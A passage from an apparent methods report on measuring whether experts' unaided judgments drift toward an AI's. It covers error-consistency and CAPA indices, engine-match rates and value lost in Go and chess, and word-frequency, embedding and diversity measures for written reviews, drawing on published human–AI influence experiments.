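This is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each judge is right or wrong, instead of to their yes-or-no answers. The adjustment for chance matters because accurate judges often agree even when their judgments are independent. Two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 82% of cases (0.81 + 0.01), compared with 50% for two who are each right half the time.

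In case A, the expected overlap is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78, which equals the observed overlap, so k is 0. In case B, the expected overlap is still 0.74, and k is (0.78 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.15. The table also includes the reviewers who lost skill and another group who improved only on cases the AI gets right. The kappa values are based on an assumed even split between yes and no.

| Situation | Reviewers' accuracy | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Error agreement | Error rate where the AI is right | Error consistency |
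|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 74% | 0.48 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Case A | 85% | 78% | 0.56 | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Case B | 80% | 78% | 0.56 | 40% | 17.8% | 0.15 |
| Skill lost on all cases | 70% | 66% | 0.32 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Improvement only where the AI is right | 84% | 78% | 0.56 | 20% | 15.6% | 0.04 |

The last row shows why error consistency should not be used alone. These reviewers have learned from the cases the AI gets right and still catch 80 of its 100 mistakes, as they did at the start. Yet k rises slightly, because a larger share of their remaining errors coincides with the AI's. A drift study should report both error consistency, which measures how far two judges' errors fall on the same cases, and error agreement, which measures how many of the AI's mistakes the reviewers miss.

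The maximum value of k is also below 1 in most real comparisons. If the reviewers in the example repeated every one of the AI's 100 mistakes while remaining 80% accurate, the overlap would be 90% and k would be 0.16 / 0.26 = 0.62. A value of 0.6 would therefore mean that the reviewers caught almost none of the AI's mistakes, but a reader who assumed that k could reach 1 would think the reviewers were still largely independent.

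Geirhos and colleagues used the index to compare people with 16 neural networks trained to recognise objects. Ten people took part in each of three experiments with altered images, such as silhouettes and line drawings. People tended to err on the same images as one another, and the networks overlapped with each other even more. Error consistency between people and networks was close to zero in two of the three experiments. Those networks are several generations old and the task was brief object recognition, so an organisation should measure its own starting value. The method also requires judges who are neither perfect nor guessing, so the case bank can't consist only of easy cases.

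### More than two answers

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, removed this limitation with an index for comparing language models, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as the two previous indices, with new definitions of observed and chance agreement:

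observed = average over cases of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)

chance = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1 / (m − 1)

CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two judges give to option o, and the sum runs over all the options for a case. The symbols p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the judges' average probabilities for the correct option, and m is the number of options. The last factor in the chance term comes from assuming that independent judges spread their wrong answers evenly over the m − 1 wrong options.

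A reviewer's single verdict counts as a probability of 1 on that option and 0 on the rest. For a language model, a study can use the share of stored runs that gave each answer as that answer's probability. When both judges give single verdicts on yes/no cases, CAPA equals error consistency.

Now suppose each of the 1,000 cases has four possible diagnoses. As in case B, the AI is right on 900, reviewers on 800, and both are wrong on 40. Chance agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 / 3 = 0.727. If reviewers give the AI's wrong diagnosis on all 40 shared errors, observed agreement is 0.78 and CAPA is 0.20. If they give the AI's wrong diagnosis on only 10 of the 40, observed agreement is 0.75 and CAPA is 0.09. Error consistency is 0.15 in both cases.

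The assumption of evenly spread errors suits the multiple-choice tests for which Goel and colleagues designed the index, where the order of the options means nothing, but it suits diagnosis less well. If one wrong diagnosis is far more tempting than the others, two unconnected judges will often both choose it, and CAPA will be above zero even though neither judge influenced the other. A study can avoid this problem by tracking changes in CAPA on the same kinds of case and ignoring its absolute level.

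Even if the value rises, exposure to the AI may not be the cause. Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers, to limit the effect of models trained from one another. Harder questions explained little of the trend. It is unknown whether people's mistakes also become more like an AI's as people gain skill, but a study cannot rule this out in advance.

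The same team found that language models used to mark written answers as right or wrong gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). A marker that resembles the AI under study therefore poses the same risk as outside experts who use that AI. It may accept some of the AI's mistakes as correct, which would leave them out of the error-agreement calculation.

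### Numerical scores

Reviewers often give a number, such as a probability of disease or a credit rating. Exact matches are then rare, and the simplest index is the mean distance:

D = average of |reviewer's score − AI's score|

Drift toward the AI is a fall in D. Correlation is a poor substitute for D because a reviewer who always scores 20 points above the AI correlates perfectly with it but never gives the same score.

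Distance shares the main weakness of raw agreement. Suppose the AI scores a case at 75 and a reviewer's score moves from 45 to 55, so the distance falls from 30 to 20. The reviewer's error has shrunk from 25 points to 15 if the true value is 70, but has grown from 0 to 10 if the true value is 45.

Two further averages help when the true values are known. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, calculated both:

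bias = average of (response − true value)

error = average of |response − true value|

A fall in both distance and error is consistent with learning. Imitation becomes more likely if error stays level or grows while bias moves toward the AI's bias. An AI that scores some cases too high and others too low can have an average bias of zero, so a study should also look at individual cases. The study can divide the reviewer's signed error by the AI's signed error on cases where the AI is far off. In the second version of the example this gives 10 / 30, so the reviewer has reproduced a third of the AI's error. This ratio is the closest numerical equivalent of error agreement, but it becomes meaningless when the AI's error is near zero.

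### Experiments that trace influence through errors

An experimenter can make an AI repeat an unusual mistake, then check whether people make the same mistake when working unaided. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, did this with the tissue-sample task described earlier, in which people judge whether an image has more dark or light cells. The simulated AI always misjudged images with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and was right on every other kind.

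The first of their three experiments tested only whether people follow such advice while they can see it. The participants were 169 psychology students. Those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten critical images, compared with 0.69 for those without it, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

The other two experiments included a phase without AI and recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. In the second, 199 people classified 60 images, half of them with the AI's help, and then everyone classified 25 alone. In the third, 197 people classified 40 images with the AI and 40 without, in one order or the other. The last experiment in Vicente and Matute's 2026 follow-up, with 243 Prolific participants, added a comparison group that never had AI help. The table gives error rates on the images that the AI always got wrong.

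| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, second: AI help at first | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, second: never helped | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third: AI help at first | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, third: AI help at first, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third: AI help at first, warned of errors | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, third: never helped | 4% | 6% |

The reported means and standard deviations give a d of about 0.5 in the 2023 experiment, and 0.7 in the 2026 experiment without a warning, for the difference in unaided judgments between participants who had been helped and those who never were. These are sizeable effects for a task that people do almost perfectly alone.

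The errors were also concentrated in one type of image. An image with 60% dark cells is the mirror image of one with 40%, and should be about as easy to classify. In the second 2023 experiment, people who had lost the AI's help got 18% of the critical images wrong but only 2% of their mirror images. General carelessness should have raised both error rates. Across all the images with a correct answer, their unaided accuracy was about 94%, compared with 98% in the group that never had help, so an overall accuracy score would have made a marked change on one type of image look minor.

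Some images in the unaided phase had equal numbers of dark and light cells and therefore no right answer. People who had worked with the AI put, on average, 2.91 of five such images in the category that the AI would have favoured, against 2.15 for the others (d = 0.37). In the third experiment the figures were 3.72 and 2.65 (d = 0.61). An organisation could add a few undecidable cases to its own bank and record which answer reviewers choose, although it could not count errors on those cases.

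Knowing that the AI made mistakes did not protect people. In the second 2023 experiment, 58% of those with AI help said they had noticed errors in its advice, and in the third, 81% of participants did. The explicit warnings in the 2026 follow-up had a more mixed effect than the headline result suggests. In the experiment that included a group who never had AI help, warned participants no longer differed significantly from that group once the AI was off, while unwarned participants did. But the direct difference between warned and unwarned participants (15% against 24%) was not statistically significant, and the warning did little while the AI was on.

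Glickman and Sharot studied whether people's judgments changed as they saw more of an AI's answers. Their 1,401 participants, also from Prolific, did several tasks. In one, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but the AI, a neural network trained on slightly biased human answers, called 65% of the arrays sad. On each of 300 trials, participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. Their first answers were locked, as in the method described earlier, but here participants always knew the AI's answer was coming.

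Before interacting with the AI, participants called 49.9% of the arrays sad. While working with it, they called 56.3% sad in their first answers (d = 0.84). This share rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. A separate group of 50 who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change. When the researchers told participants that the AI was a person, the bias still grew, but less, reaching 55.3% in the last block.

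This result shows another weakness of kappa. People who learn to say "sad" more often because the AI does so have been influenced by it, but the chance correction removes part of that influence from the score. With an AI that calls 65% of arrays sad, a participant whose own share rises from 50.7% to 61.4% raises chance agreement from 50.2% to 53.4%, and kappa subtracts that increase as coincidence.

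In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. One algorithm gave answers that were about 25 points too high. Participants' own estimates, made before they saw its answer, rose from 0.6 points too high at baseline to 2.7 points too high (d = 0.28). This increase was roughly a twelfth of the algorithm's bias. Another 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, and their bias averaged 5.0 points (d = 0.72).

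Another algorithm always gave the true percentage, and participants' average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 while they worked with it (d = 0.32). Any drift toward this algorithm made participants more accurate, because their distance from its answers was also their distance from the truth. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equally large effects. Reviewers' own impressions are therefore a weak guide to whether an AI has changed their judgment.

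In the third task, participants looked at pictures of financial managers made by a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. 85% of the pictures showed white men. Before and after looking at them, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% after. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

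None of these experiments recruited experts. Vicente and Matute describe their participants as non-experts, and the follow-up's sessions lasted about 13 or 14 minutes. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the bias lasts. A radiologist has years of practice that could limit an AI's influence, but may also see its answers thousands of times, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for experts.

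### When the AI is better than its users

The studies most similar in design to a workplace drift study concern corporate credit ratings. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports two main studies and four supplementary ones, each with three sessions. Participants estimated a company's rating, saw advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were, and could then revise their estimate. Over time, their initial estimates moved closer to the AI's advice. According to the researchers' own account, the Journal of Management Studies' *The Confidence Equation*, accuracy improved over the same sessions, and a replication with full-time employees gave broadly similar results.

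*When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy*, an earlier conference paper by Lee, Woo and colleagues, describes two such experiments. They recruited 122 and 135 business students in South Korea, some of them on MBA courses. Each participant rated 30 anonymised companies on a 20-point scale, ten per session, over about two months. The researchers measured similarity as the absolute difference between a participant's initial estimate and the AI's advice.

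In the first experiment, the distance shrank by about 0.04 rating points with each further company. In the second, where participants also saw the company's rating from the previous year, it grew by 0.08 points per company. Both slopes come from a statistical model with separate terms for each session, so they measure change within a session and provide little evidence about change across two months, the timescale that matters most for drift.

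The later studies show convergence more clearly than they show its cause. When an AI is more accurate than its users, a user who improves will usually move closer to it. Suppose a participant's estimates typically miss the true rating by 5 points, the AI's miss by 2.5, and the errors are independent and average out to zero. The typical distance between them is √(5² + 2.5²) = 5.6 points. If practice alone cuts the participant's typical miss to 4 points, the distance falls to √(4² + 2.5²) = 4.7 points, even though the participant has learned nothing from the AI.

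The participants could have improved through practice on 30 companies and feedback on their accuracy. In the conference experiments, they also worked from the same 18 facts about each company as the AI did, so learning to weigh those facts properly would bring anyone closer to a model that already weighed them well. Every group in those experiments also received AI advice, so the experiments don't show how much people would have improved from practice and feedback alone. About half the participants had a version of the AI that learned from users' initial estimates, so some of the movement could have been the AI moving toward the users.

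The most informative companies would be those that the AI rated badly wrong. A participant who is learning to imitate the AI should move closer to its ratings of these companies, while one who is getting better at rating should usually move away. The shared data complicate even this test, because a company's misleading accounts could lead a skilled analyst and the AI to the same error independently.

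## Engine-match rates

The credit-rating experiments could not show how participants would have developed without an AI. Board games offer better evidence because professional players record every move, and the records go back to decades before strong AI existed. Researchers compare these moves with those chosen by an engine, a program that evaluates positions and picks moves. Professionals now train with engines but play tournaments without them, so tournament records show how they play unaided.

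### Counting matches

For a player's recorded moves, the match rate is:

match rate = moves that match the engine's first choice / moves counted

To calculate an engine-match rate, a researcher fixes the engine's version and settings, runs it on each recorded position and compares its first choice with the player's move. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, a study of online chess, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) found that the engine Stockfish chose the same move in only 69% of positions when the limit on how far ahead it could search was 11 as when it was 15, so a researcher has to keep the limit the same for every period.

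Some moves reveal little about a player's judgment, because players memorise standard openings and some positions have only one sensible move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg discarded the first ten moves of each game, five per player, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the player's clock. They kept forced moves, but found that engines matched people more often when the best move was much better than the second best. In many such positions the best move is an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece. A researcher can exclude forced moves by dropping every position in which the second-best move gives a winning probability at least, say, 10 percentage points lower than the best move. The cut-off has to be the same in every period, because a stricter one removes more of the easy matches.

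### Value lost per move

A match rate counts an excellent alternative as a miss. Suppose an engine estimates that moves A and B would each give a player a 62% chance of winning and move C a 55% chance, and it lists A first. A player who chooses B and a player who chooses C both fail to match, although B is as good as A. *Value lost* measures the difference in quality instead:

value lost = average of (chance of winning after the engine's best move − chance of winning after the player's move)

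Choosing B loses nothing, and choosing C loses 7 percentage points. The two measures can therefore change independently. The table shows 100 moves by one player at the start and after two possible changes.

| Situation | Engine's first choice | Equally good alternative | Weaker move | Average cost of a weaker move | Match rate | Value lost per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 40 | 30 | 5 points | 30% | 1.5 points |
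| Player adopts the engine's preferences | 45 | 25 | 30 | 5 points | 45% | 1.5 points |
| Player makes smaller mistakes | 30 | 40 | 30 | 2 points | 30% | 0.6 points |

A study needs to track both value lost and the match rate to detect both the improvement in play and the change in preferences. Positions with two equally good moves are especially useful for detecting drift, because better play cannot explain why someone increasingly picks the one the engine happens to list first. These positions resemble the images in Vicente and Matute's experiments that had equal numbers of dark and light cells. A rise in matches in these positions still doesn't prove AI influence, since players also copy one another.

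Value lost also has a weakness, because the engine does the grading. Any move that matches the engine's first choice scores zero, even if the engine is wrong. In Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory, this probably matters little, because engines are so much stronger than people. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against the engine KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*), but he had a two-stone head start. He had never won with so small a handicap in training, according to the Chinese newspaper report *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (羊城晚报, 2026). KataGo does make mistakes, though. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested it on endgame puzzles for which an exact solver can find the best moves, and it scored 90.8%.

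### Scoring old games with a modern engine

The main strength of both measures is that a researcher can run a modern engine on games that people played before it existed. The old games provide a baseline from before anyone could have learned from a strong engine, and the fixed engine serves as the reference model.

In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Choi, Kim and colleagues used this approach to study 25,033 professional Go games from 2015 to 2019. They scored the first 30 moves of each game, a total of 750,990 moves by 1,242 players, with a single version of the engine Leela Zero from May 2020. The computation took about three months. They divided the period at February 2017, when an update to an earlier program, Leela, gave the public its first engine at least as good as the best human players.

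Before that update, the average professional move gave a winning probability 2.47 percentage points lower than Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards the gap was about 0.756 points smaller, a fall of 30.5%. Players had already been improving, but only by about 0.007 points per quarter. After the release, the rate of improvement rose by 0.116 points per quarter. Players also made fewer large errors, and the worst mistake in a typical game became smaller.

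A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes around the same time, so the team also compared players from China and South Korea with players from Japan, where interest in Go AI was much lower. The Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.230 to 0.315 points more than the Japanese players. Japanese players used the programs too, so this comparison probably understates the effect.

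The results are strong evidence that access to engines changed how professionals play, but weaker evidence that they began to choose the engine's moves, because value lost can fall without any increase in exact matches. South Korea's national team also trained with Leela Zero, the engine that graded the games, so copying one of its mistakes would have improved a player's score. Rescoring the games with an engine the players had not used would check for this.

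In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016, the year DeepMind's AlphaGo beat former world champion Lee Sedol.

The team also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. After 2016, players departed from known sequences sooner. Their new moves also got better. Before strong AI, a novel move was on average about 0.61 points worse than a familiar one at the same stage of the game, compared with about 0.09 points worse afterwards. Players could therefore have become both more like an AI and less like earlier players.

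### Copied moves and better judgment

Professionals could have improved simply by memorising engines' moves. A player who has memorised an engine's move in a position has already seen the AI's answer to that case, so the move is not an unaided judgment as defined earlier, even if the player makes it alone at a tournament.

In one of several tests of the memorisation explanation, Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of their data. The quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016, so copying KataGo's first choices can't be the whole explanation. However, a player could have copied KataGo's second choice or the first choice of a different engine.

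The evidence from later in the game is more convincing. By move 21, 99% of the games had reached a sequence that nobody in the database had played before, so players could hardly have memorised a reply to the whole position. Yet move quality improved for moves 21 to 50, and also for moves made just after an opponent had departed from the engine's preferred line. Some memorised knowledge could still help, because familiar patterns can appear in one corner of an otherwise new position. Even so, players seem to have learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions.

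Choi and colleagues found that the effect was concentrated in the opening. Over the first 30 moves, younger players improved by 0.209 points more than older ones. Over the first 180 moves, the difference was 0.053 points. If most games lasted that long, the difference averaged only about 0.02 points for moves 31 to 180, a tenth of its size in the opening. The researchers suggest that players see similar opening positions repeatedly in training but see any particular later position only once.

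Which moves to exclude therefore depends on the question. A study of whether engines changed professional Go should include the opening, because most of the change took place there. Researchers studying drift in unaided judgment should instead report the opening separately and rely mainly on positions that the players had not studied with an engine.

### Why 37.5% means little without a baseline

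The best-known match rate in Go is Shin Jin-seo's. *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (Michelle Kim, MIT Technology Review, February 2026) reported that his moves matched AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all the players studied. The article attributes both numbers to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk (Go) League, but does not name the engine, explain which moves the league counted or give a match rate from before strong AI. Griffin (2026), in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, reproduces the passage. 羊城晚报 later repeated the two percentages without naming a source, so its report does not add independent support.

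The 9-point gap could reflect training with AI, playing strength, or both. Shin Jin-seo spends most of his waking hours studying KataGo when he prepares for a match, and he says he has to follow its suggestions to some extent. He is also the strongest player in the world, and a stronger player may find the engine's preferred move more often without having learned it from an engine.

The league could help separate these explanations by scoring games from before 2017 with the same engine and counting rules, since the current figures don't show how much of Shin Jin-seo's lead predates strong engines. If he had matched the engine 35% of the time and the average player 26%, he would already have been 9 points ahead, and both rates would have risen by 2.5 points since. If he had matched it 29% of the time and the average player 28%, nearly all of his lead would have appeared after strong engines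 became available.

The league's match rates aren't directly comparable with those of Shin and colleagues, who counted only the first 60 moves, including familiar openings. The league may also have used different rules or a different engine. The 40% match rate in Shin and colleagues' data, which begin 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, is therefore little evidence that professionals of past decades played more like an AI than Shin Jin-seo, whose rate is 37.5%.

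McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's chess study shows how high an ordinary match rate can be. They took games from the website Lichess, where the average rating is 1525, and divided the players into nine skill levels, with ratings from about 1100 to 1900. Each level had 10,000 games and roughly 500,000 positions. The chess engine Stockfish matched people's moves 33% to 41% of the time, depending on the search limit and the players' skill. One version of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, matched them 40% of the time whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

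The engines did not agree with each other much more often. The strongest version of Stockfish in the study matched the same version of Leela in 40% of positions, and the strongest versions of the two engines agreed only 47% of the time. A 40% match rate can therefore come from a weak amateur or from an engine that beats every human player.

The researchers also built Maia, a model trained on human games instead of games against itself, to predict what people would play. It matched human moves up to about 53% of the time, more often than any of the stronger engines did. An AI trained on people's decisions may therefore agree with them often before they have seen its answers. Many AI systems in expert workplaces are trained this way, so their starting agreement with reviewers could be high.

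With its highest search limit, Stockfish matched the moves of players rated 1900 about 5 percentage points more often than those of players rated 1100. Skill could also explain part of Shin Jin-seo's lead. However, the chess percentages cannot serve as a baseline for Go, or for chess players never exposed to engines, because online players can study with engines. A useful baseline has to come from the same game, engine and counting rules, and preferably from the same players before exposure.

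### Applying the method to expert review

Organisations can also score old decisions with a fixed model. Suppose a hospital introduced an AI in 2025 and only later began to worry that its radiologists' judgments were drifting toward the AI's. It could run a frozen copy of the AI on scans from 2019 to 2024 and compare the answers with the radiologists' original reports. This would show how often the radiologists agreed with the AI before they had seen any of its answers. An organisation that did not collect unaided judgments before introducing an AI may have no other way to recover a starting value.

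The comparison works only if the model did not learn from the archived cases. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so the old tournament games did not shape its choices. A medical model may have learned from the hospital's own records, as the SickKids model did. Such a model would tend to agree unusually well with the old decisions, so a later rise in agreement would look smaller than it was. The hospital should exclude any case the developers used for training. If the model is a language model, the hospital should also remove notes written after the decision, because they may reveal what the reviewer decided or what happened to the patient.

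Value lost is harder to apply outside Go. A Go engine can estimate the consequences of any move, including one that nobody has played, far better than a professional can. Most expert work has no comparable standard. Suppose a medical model gives a child's kidney a 70% probability of obstruction and a clinician calls it clear. By the model's estimate, the clinician has a 30% chance of being right, so the clinician's answer appears to lose 40 percentage points of accuracy even if the child turns out to be healthy. If the clinician starts to copy the model, this apparent loss falls to zero. A measure that treats the AI as the truth will therefore record every move toward the AI as an improvement. An organisation should instead calculate the losses from misses and false alarms using confirmed outcomes, and report them with error agreement.

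The meaning of a match rate also depends on the number of options. An empty Go board has 361 places for a stone, so a player who picked one at random would match the engine about 0.3% of the time. A 37.5% match rate is far above chance in Go, but it would be below chance on a yes/no task where chance agreement is 50%. Match rate and value lost can differ when several options are equally good, but if a reviewer and an AI disagree on a yes/no case with a definite answer, one of them is wrong. Match rates suit tasks with more room for choice, such as deciding which of several acceptable treatments to recommend or which part of a program to examine first.

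Finally, the cases experts review change more than the rules of a board game do. Besides the shifts in patient mix discussed earlier, hospitals buy new scanners, and a model trained on recent images may perform badly on old ones. Suppose radiologists are right on 85% of yes/no cases every year, while the frozen model is right on 75% of the old scans and 90% of the new ones. If their errors are independent, agreement rises from 67.5% to 78%, even though the radiologists have not changed. The hospital should therefore check the model's accuracy separately for each period and compare scans of similar type and difficulty.

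Even in Go, the cases are not completely constant, because players choose the openings that lead to later positions. Someone who has studied an engine's openings may steer games toward positions where the engine's next move is easier to find. Most reviewers have less control over which cases they judge, but an organisation can create a similar problem by sending them different cases after it introduces an AI. If the AI handles the simple cases alone, reviewers will see a larger share of difficult ones, and their agreement with the AI may fall even while their judgment drifts toward it.

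## Measuring style and diversity in written reviews

Many expert reviewers explain their verdicts in writing. A journal referee lists a manuscript's faults, and a radiologist describes what a scan shows before drawing a conclusion. An organisation can examine whether these texts are becoming more like the AI's and whether they are becoming more like one another. Each change needs its own measure because either can happen alone. If a hospital introduces a reporting template, its radiologists' reports will become more alike, possibly while moving further from the AI's. If reviewers each pick up a different habit from the AI, they can all move closer to it while staying about as different from one another as before.

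### Words the AI favours

The simplest index of similarity to an AI's style is how often reviewers use the words it favours. Language models overuse certain words, of which "delve" is the best-known example. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, scored words by comparing human-written texts with versions that OpenAI's GPT models had edited. A drift study can score words in a similar way, using the AI's reviews and the reviews that experts wrote on the same cases before they had seen any of its answers:

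word score = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(h / (1 − h))

Here a is the share of the AI's reviews that contain the word, and h is the share of the early human reviews that do. If "robust" appears in 30% of the AI's reviews and 10% of the early human ones, its score is 1.35. A score of zero means the word appears in the same share of both sets of reviews.

The researchers then fix a list of, say, the 40 highest-scoring words and count them in unaided reviews from each period. They should choose the list from one set of early reviews and take the starting count from another. Otherwise the list would include words that reviewers happened to use rarely in the first set, and the count would rise later even without drift.

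Vocabulary also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so the study needs control words:

relative rise = (f₁ / f₀) / (c₁ / c₀)

where f₀ and f₁ are the rates of the AI-favoured words before and after, and c₀ and c₁ are the rates of the control words. Suppose the favoured words rise from 12 to 15 per 1,000 words of review, or 25%, while the controls rise from 20 to 21, or 5%. The relative rise is 1.25 / 1.05 = 1.19, so use of the favoured words grew 19% more than general changes in vocabulary would predict.

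Researchers disagree about which control words to use. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, used synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". This holds the topic fairly constant, but a writer may switch from "explore" to "delve", which raises one count and lowers the other. Yakura and colleagues avoided close synonyms for this reason. They chose words that the GPT models neither favoured nor avoided, and weighted them so that their combined frequency tracked the favoured word's before ChatGPT's release. That method needs years of monthly data, which few reviewing organisations have. A fixed list of unrelated words that were about equally common at the start is a workable substitute.

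### Function words and embeddings

A reviewer who has read about "delve" can avoid it. Function words such as "the", "of" and "but" are harder to control because people choose them largely without thinking. A study can compare a reviewer's profile of these words with the AI's:

profile distance = average over words of |r − a| / s

where r is the reviewer's rate per 1,000 words, a is the AI's rate, and s is the standard deviation of the rate among reviewers at the start. Dividing by s stops very common words from dominating the result. A fall in the distance means that the reviewer's style has moved toward the AI's.

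People do adjust their function words to a chatbot while they talk to it. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages and measured

convergence = P(reply uses a type of word, given that the message did) − P(reply uses it)

In English, the users' average was 0.035, meaning that they were 3.5 percentage points more likely than usual to use a given type of function word if ChatGPT had just used it. In conversations between people, the averages ranged from 0.020 to 0.036. The users' scores did not rise consistently during a conversation, and the study did not test whether any effect lasted beyond the conversation. ChatGPT adapted to its users about twice as much as they adapted to it, averaging 0.068. This is another reason to keep reviewers' own text out of the AI's prompt.

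Neither word lists nor function words capture what a review says about the case. For that, researchers use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

A and B are the two embeddings, A · B is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖A‖ is the length of A. For written reviews, the closest equivalent of raw agreement is the average similarity between each unaided review and the AI's review of the same case, which the reviewer has not seen.

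The level of this similarity means little by itself, because two texts about the same case will resemble each other whoever wrote them. Measuring each review's similarity to the AI's reviews of other cases as well is more informative. If both figures rise, reviewers have probably adopted the AI's general style or layout. If only the same-case figure rises, they are probably making more of the same points as the AI about the case. The comparison model's reviews also help, but their usefulness is limited because chatbots resemble one another. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Wenger and Kenett in which 22 chatbots gave answers to creativity tests that were much more alike than those of 102 people. A reviewer who picks up one model's habits may therefore move toward the comparison model as well.

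### The effective number of verdicts

To find out whether reviewers are becoming more like one another, it is easiest to begin with their verdicts. The *effective number* of distinct verdicts on a case is

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … )

where each p is the share of reviewers who gave a particular verdict. The sum of squares is the probability that two reviewers drawn at random, with replacement, gave the same verdict. Ecologists call this probability the Simpson index and use it to describe the variety of species in a habitat. If four verdicts are equally common, the sum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If everyone agrees, it is 1.

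Suppose 40% of a journal's reviewers choose major revision for a manuscript, 30% minor revision, 20% rejection and 10% acceptance. The squares of these shares sum to 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the effective number of verdicts is 1 / 0.30 = 3.33. Two years later, 70% of reviewers of a comparable manuscript choose major revision, and 10% choose each of the other three verdicts. The sum is now 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, and the effective number has fallen to 1 / 0.52 = 1.92.

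Reviewers have clearly become more alike, but whether they have moved toward the AI depends on its verdict:

| AI's verdict on both manuscripts | Reviewers who agree with it at the start | Reviewers who agree with it two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Major revision | 40% | 70% |
| Minor revision | 30% | 10% |
| Reject | 20% | 10% |
| Accept | 10% | 10% |

The effective number falls from 3.33 to 1.92 in every row, but agreement with the AI rises only in the first. Agreement can also rise while verdicts become more varied. If reviewers moved from the 70/10/10/10 split to the 40/30/20/10 split and the AI favoured minor revision, agreement with it would triple.

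A study should calculate the effective number separately for each case and then average the results. If it pools all the verdicts first, reviewers who agree perfectly on every manuscript will still appear diverse, because the manuscripts differ. The number of reviewers per case also has to stay the same. A panel of n reviewers gives an average sum of squares of S + (1 − S) / n, where S is the true value. If S is 0.30, ten reviewers give an average of 0.37, or an effective number of 2.7, while five give 0.44, or about 2.3. An organisation that halved its panel would seem to have lost variety even if nobody's judgment had changed.

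The usual measure of diversity in reviewers' written reasons is mean pairwise similarity, the average cosine similarity over all pairs of reviews of the same case. Another option is the diversity growth rate, the number of new ideas each additional text contributes. Moon and colleagues used it on 2,200 college admissions essays and found that each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. The gap widened as they included more essays, so comparing small groups may understate the difference.

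An experiment with short stories addresses both questions. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some had no AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and others could ask for up to five. The researchers scored each story's similarity to an AI idea and to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

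Stories written without AI scored 82.85 for similarity to AI ideas that the writers had never seen, so a similarity score needs a baseline. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 4.3 points, and access to five raised it by 4.1. The stories also became more similar to other people's, by 0.9 and 0.7 points respectively, or roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories. These writers had the AI's ideas available, so the experiment does not show whether unaided work drifts toward AI.

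*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking*, a 2026 study of student essays, argues that researchers need texts by people alone, by AI alone and by people using AI to see where the mixed texts converge. A drift study can similarly compare early unaided reviews, AI reviews and later unaided reviews.

### Less variety in published writing

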